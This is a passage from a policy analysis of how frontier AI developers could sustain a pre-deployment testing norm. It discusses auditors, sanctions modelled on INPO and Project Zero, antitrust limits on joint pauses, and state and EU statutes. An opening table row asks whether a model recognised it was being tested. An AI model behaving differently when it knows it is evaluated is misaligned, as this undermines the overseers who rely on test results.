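| Did the model recognise the tests? | Its written reasoning, and samples of its behaviour in ordinary use |

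Rivals need far less than this. The auditor could publish the testing dates, the thresholds the model crossed, any exceptions the developer made, and the date internal use began. None of this would reveal how the developer built the model. The contract should let the auditor publish these facts without the developer's approval, since rivals will reasonably discount a favourable summary if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one.

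An auditor that rarely fails anyone won't create much trust. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival tests properly, and the auditor passes 95% of companies that do. For a pass to raise the estimate above the 2/3 needed in the stag hunt, the auditor must fail more than half of the companies that don't. A pass raises the estimate to 76% if the auditor fails 70% of those companies, but only to 61% if it fails 40%, in which case the developer still won't test.

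Auditors also depend on complete records. A company that left a model out of its logs could pass an honest audit, and the people most likely to notice the omission would be its own employees. Partly for this reason, METR recommends much stronger whistleblower protections to give outsiders more confidence that companies follow their published policies.

The signatories of the White House accord have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. An auditor with access to test logs and launch decisions could reveal a breach after one release instead of several. If the auditor sees only the company's written procedures, a developer could skip tests and still pass.

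## Sanctions, antitrust and law

Catching a developer that skipped its tests achieves little unless the developer then loses something. The strength of the deterrent is roughly the size of the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a developer gains 2 points by skipping tests while its rival runs them. If only half of breaches are detected, the penalty must be at least 4 points to offset that gain. Rivals, insurers, customers and governments can all impose losses, and older industries have tried most of these options.

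### Nuclear plants, chemical plants and software flaws

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States joined. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant from 1 to 5.

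INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the companies' chief executives hear them at a meeting in front of their peers, and the industry's insurer charges more for badly graded plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, stands behind INPO. Joseph Rees describes how this works in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In 1987 the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote a scathing letter for the owner's board to read, and within weeks the company's two top executives were leaving.

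The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. INPO doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) trace a 10% improvement in operating performance to later deregulation and consolidation. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members.

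In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The chemical industry's main American trade association responded in 1988 by making a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members promised to follow the programme's codes and reported on their own progress. Nobody inspected them, and the association expelled no members for falling short.

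Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry can hardly regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because companies join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

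In two later papers, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that the programme raised members' toxic emissions by about 16% relative to similar plants, but cut their accidents by about 69%. An accident halts production and injures the company's own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. An AI programme without penalties might similarly neglect dangers to outsiders.

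Security researchers can penalize software vendors that are slow to fix flaws, without going through an industry association. Researchers who find a flaw usually report it to the vendor privately, and vendors used to leave many of these reports unanswered for months. Google's Project Zero, a security research team founded in 2014, made a 90-day deadline the best-known standard. If the vendor hasn't fixed the flaw by then, the team publishes the details. Vendors fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that the team reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021, and their average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years. Publishing an unfixed flaw also helps attackers, so the arrangement serves users well only if researchers rarely have to do it.

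### What carries over to AI developers

The 90-day deadline works without any of the conditions usually used to explain INPO's success, which were that it had few members, that they shared the blame for one another's accidents, and that a strong regulator backed them.

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | Software vendors | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About 55 at the start | About 180 | Thousands | A handful |
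| One company's accident hurts the others | Badly | Yes | Hardly | Increasingly |
| A regulator can stop them | Yes | In part | No | In part |
| They compete for the same customers | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders check them | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes |

INPO and the deadline both have outside checking and a penalty that somebody actually applies, while Responsible Care had neither. A small number of companies and shared blame matter mostly because they give the companies the means and the motive to discipline one another.

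An independent auditor would suit AI better than peer inspection. There are few frontier developers. Ryan Baasch, a White House official, counted "at least five" American ones in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But the strongest Chinese developers don't belong to any American industry group. Nuclear operators in the 1980s also mostly had local monopolies, so a plant that closed for repairs didn't lose its customers to the companies whose engineers had inspected it. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, so OpenAI would have good reason to refuse an inspection by Anthropic's engineers.

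AI developers share blame for one another's accidents. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups cited the summer's accidents as proof that AI companies in general "cannot be trusted" to set safety rules. This gives each company a reason to care how the others behave, though a weaker one than nuclear operators had, because a developer with a reputation for caution might win customers after a rival's accident.

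The US government has shown that it can stop a model. Its export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, and the model was unavailable for 18 days, even though Anthropic had tested it and had broken no published rule. By contrast, INPO's members could expect less trouble from the nuclear regulator if they ran their plants well. Developers have much less reason to keep up testing or staged release if the government intervenes unpredictably.

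Under an AI version of Project Zero's 90-day deadline, outside testers would report a dangerous fault privately, then publish its existence and severity on a fixed date unless the developer had repaired it. They could leave out details that would help an attacker. The obstacle is that testers can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and a developer can choose a more lenient tester next time. Project Zero, by contrast, can examine almost any product on sale without permission. Like auditors, testers would also need a protected right to publish.

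### When an agreement among rivals is illegal

Developers that agree to wait for one another may be breaking competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output.

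In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) argues that an agreed pause is in form a limit on output. A company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement. The risk of a joint pause grows with each feature that would make it work, because commitments, notices, inspections and penalties all help to prove that the companies had an agreement. A shared auditor is easier to defend than a contract among the developers, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

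Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

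Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed such a case on September 18. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026), they allege that the four companies unlawfully agreed to slow down, mainly on September 12, when the others publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal within hours. The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, which they say lowers the value of what subscribers pay for, but not to any company slowing down by itself.

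The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour alone isn't enough. But a public exchange of promises, which is the best way for developers to create common knowledge, is also the best evidence that they conspired. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government to mediate talks among developers, or at least enable them. An official's approval doesn't make an agreement legal, though, as the Supreme Court ruled in a 1940 case involving oil companies.

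European law leaves more room for a justification. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place. Companies that misjudge whether their agreement qualifies risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

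Two cases illustrate what kinds of agreement between competitors antitrust law allows and forbids. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. The agreement limited output, but the Commission estimated that its benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' agreement on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

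A shared minimum is therefore much safer legally than a shared maximum. If developers agree to run at least certain tests, each can still test more and launch as soon as it has finished. An agreement that nobody launches before March would hold back a developer that finished earlier. The table gives the likely legal treatment of several kinds of agreement, though no court has yet ruled on any of them for AI.

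| Agreement among developers | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Common test methods, or a common scale for jailbreaks | Low, if any company can use them and do more |
| Sharing reports of accidents and faults | Low, unless the reports reveal prices or launch dates |
| A minimum set of tests before each release | Moderate, because it sets a standard but also causes some delay |
| A fixed waiting period, or a joint pause after a failed test | High, especially in the United States |
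| A cap on how capable models may be | High, because it limits the quality of the product |

Pre-deployment testing can become a shared norm with modest legal risk. Coordinating staged releases is harder, because developers would be agreeing on when customers get the product. Each developer can lawfully stage its own releases and hope that rivals follow, but asking them to commit to doing the same may be legally risky.

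### Making room for safety agreements

Some of the fear of antitrust liability may be exaggerated. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks joint testing and the sharing of incident reports would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but argues that uncertainty deters companies anyway. The two federal antitrust agencies added to that uncertainty in December 2024, when they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

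Those guidelines would have been of limited use to AI developers. They presumed joint research lawful if at least three independent research efforts remained outside it. With five frontier developers, that presumption would have covered joint work by at most two, but a shared norm has to include all five.

There are several possible remedies:

- The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it would challenge a plan. This often takes months.
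- The agencies can write new guidelines. They asked for comments in February 2026, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which usually argues against regulation, asked them for a safe harbour for AI safety work. But guidelines don't bind private plaintiffs or the states.
- Congress can widen a 1993 law under which courts judge joint research by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government also face only single damages. At present the law requires a contract and excludes limits on output.
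- Congress can write a new exemption.

On July 23, members of both parties proposed an antitrust exemption in the U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) and a matching Senate bill. A June draft of the exemption, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would let companies share information about listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. They could also coordinate on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the training, testing or release of a model, if they first told the government in writing which danger they meant to address and what they planned to restrict. In court, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for that purpose.

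Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped develop the bill, gives an example close to testing. The government's voluntary review lasts up to 30 days. Several developers might be willing to give the government more time with a new model, but none would want to do so alone, and their lawyers would probably stop them from agreeing to do it together. The exemption would let each developer promise more time on the condition that the others do the same.

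The June draft would also keep companies' notices confidential. This would protect sensitive details, but customers and smaller rivals might not learn that the leading developers had agreed to hold back a product. Publishing the length of each delay and the danger that prompted it would make abuse easier to spot.

Abuse is a reasonable fear, because incumbents have used safety rules against competitors before. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring learned that a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and won narrowly. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the manufacturers could be liable under antitrust law. Leading AI developers could do something similar by agreeing on tests that only they could afford, or by calling a pause whenever a newcomer was about to catch up.

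The Trump administration has accused large AI companies of seeking an antitrust exemption to protect themselves from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The two requests are consistent if the companies are afraid to slow down alone. But a cartel would make the same requests, so the terms of an exemption matter more than the companies' motives. An exemption is less likely to shelter incumbents if it covers only short delays triggered by an independent tester and any company can join on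 the same conditions.

If a statute required the tests or the delay, developers would not need an agreement, and complying with it would not be a conspiracy.

### What the statutes require

A statute can replace a norm by requiring the same conduct and punishing violations. It can also set a minimum and leave developers to do more by custom, or only require them to disclose what they do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require disclosure, while the EU's AI Act sets a minimum.

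| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Testing | No set tests, but large developers must follow their own published framework | Much the same | Developers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing |
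| Disclosure | Safety framework, and a report by the day of release | Much the same | Technical documentation for regulators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
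| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Enacted, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The law doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

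But SB 53 does turn a voluntary policy into an enforceable one. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The dispute shows a weakness in the approach, because a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to write a vaguer one.

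New York's legislature first passed a stricter RAISE Act, which would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul accepted follows California's law much more closely. *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House was preparing its own AI security policy at the time.

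The EU goes further, requiring developers to test and to reduce the risks they find, and allowing the Commission to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show they comply. Signatories give the Commission a safety report on each model, normally before release, and use independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, whereas SecureBio had about 15 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Signatories also promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

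OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to evaluate its models because the EU AI Act also binds companies that don't sign the code. Under a purely voluntary pledge, Meta's refusal would leave the other companies unsure what they could rely on it to do.

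For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of sales, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. Neither amount is a reliable measure of deterrence until regulators show how often they will impose fines. The Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months.

None of the three laws requires a staged release.

### The bill that one senator stopped

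On September 29, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a law that would have made government testing compulsory. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, gives its name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would have

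- created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls;
- required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release;
- required them to have safety plans;
- required them to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

The 45-day requirement would have addressed much of the race argument, at least among companies under American law, because no developer could have gained a lead by allowing less time than the others. Warner's earlier bill was milder. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the July bill would have required developers to let the government test their models, but not to fix what the tests found or wait for approval.

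Warner used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said that the bill gave the board and the department too much power, that he wanted a role for independent judges, and that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. The Senate never voted, so the episode doesn't show that a majority opposed compulsory testing. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, had called for compulsory testing in the *Washington Post* the same day.

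Cruz was working on his own bill with senators from both parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report on a draft that would impose a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. Meanwhile, states have turned to the courts. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Florida has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

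### Whether law weakens or supports a norm

Some economists warn that a legal penalty can weaken the motives that kept people behaving well without it. The classic evidence is Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten Israeli day-care centres. Six centres began to fine parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, but once there was a fine they saw lateness as a service they could buy.

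Developers could react in the same way. A company that used to argue about how much testing was enough might ask its lawyers for the legal minimum and do no more. Rivals would also find it harder to blame a company that had done everything the law required.

The opposite claim is that law supports a norm by making each developer surer of the others. The stag hunt shows how. With the payoffs used earlier, a developer tests if it is more than 2/3 sure that its rival will. Let f be the expected penalty for skipping tests, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The penalty lowers both payoffs from skipping, so the trust threshold becomes

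p* = (2 − f) / 3

An expected penalty of half a point lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. The penalty is far too small to force anyone to test, but it makes testing worthwhile for developers that trust their rivals only moderately. They also have more reason to trust each other, because each knows that the others face the same penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, skipping is always better by 2 points, so a half-point penalty changes nothing. The expected penalty would have to exceed 2 points to make testing worthwhile.

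The same formula shows the effect of crowding out, where a fine replaces blame instead of adding to it. If the original payoffs already included one point of blame for skipping, the total penalty for skipping would fall by half a point and the threshold would rise to 83%. The fine's effect therefore depends on whether people still blame a company that has paid it.

Informal sanctions would probably still matter if developers also faced legal fines. A parent who pays a fine for picking up a child twenty minutes late owes nothing more, but a developer fined for releasing an untested model would also face headlines, lawsuits and questions from its own staff. Nuclear operators had a regulator with far greater powers than California's, and INPO's private grades still mattered to them. Fines could more plausibly weaken the norm against small, routine breaches such as a late report, especially if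 the fine equals only 26 minutes of the developer's sales.

There is also a little evidence that developers still do more than the law requires. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the 10^26 threshold, so SB 53 probably didn't require public reports on them, but Anthropic published system cards for its main models anyway. European law may have required evaluations of the same models, but it doesn't require a developer to publish hundreds of pages about the results. Anthropic may have done so because it expected its rivals to, or because candid cards are good for its reputation.

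Laws that set minimum standards or expose conduct seem more likely to stabilize a testing norm than to displace it, if the penalties are large enough to be taken seriously. The day-care study raises a different concern, because the old restraint didn't return when the fine ended. Supporters quoted by Capitol Releases say the FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would have developers publish frameworks and file reports before deployment. But according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the act would immediately override state laws on catastrophic risk, while the private auditing market meant to oversee developers would take years to set up. During those years, developers that had come to treat the state laws as their standard would have no auditors to replace them.
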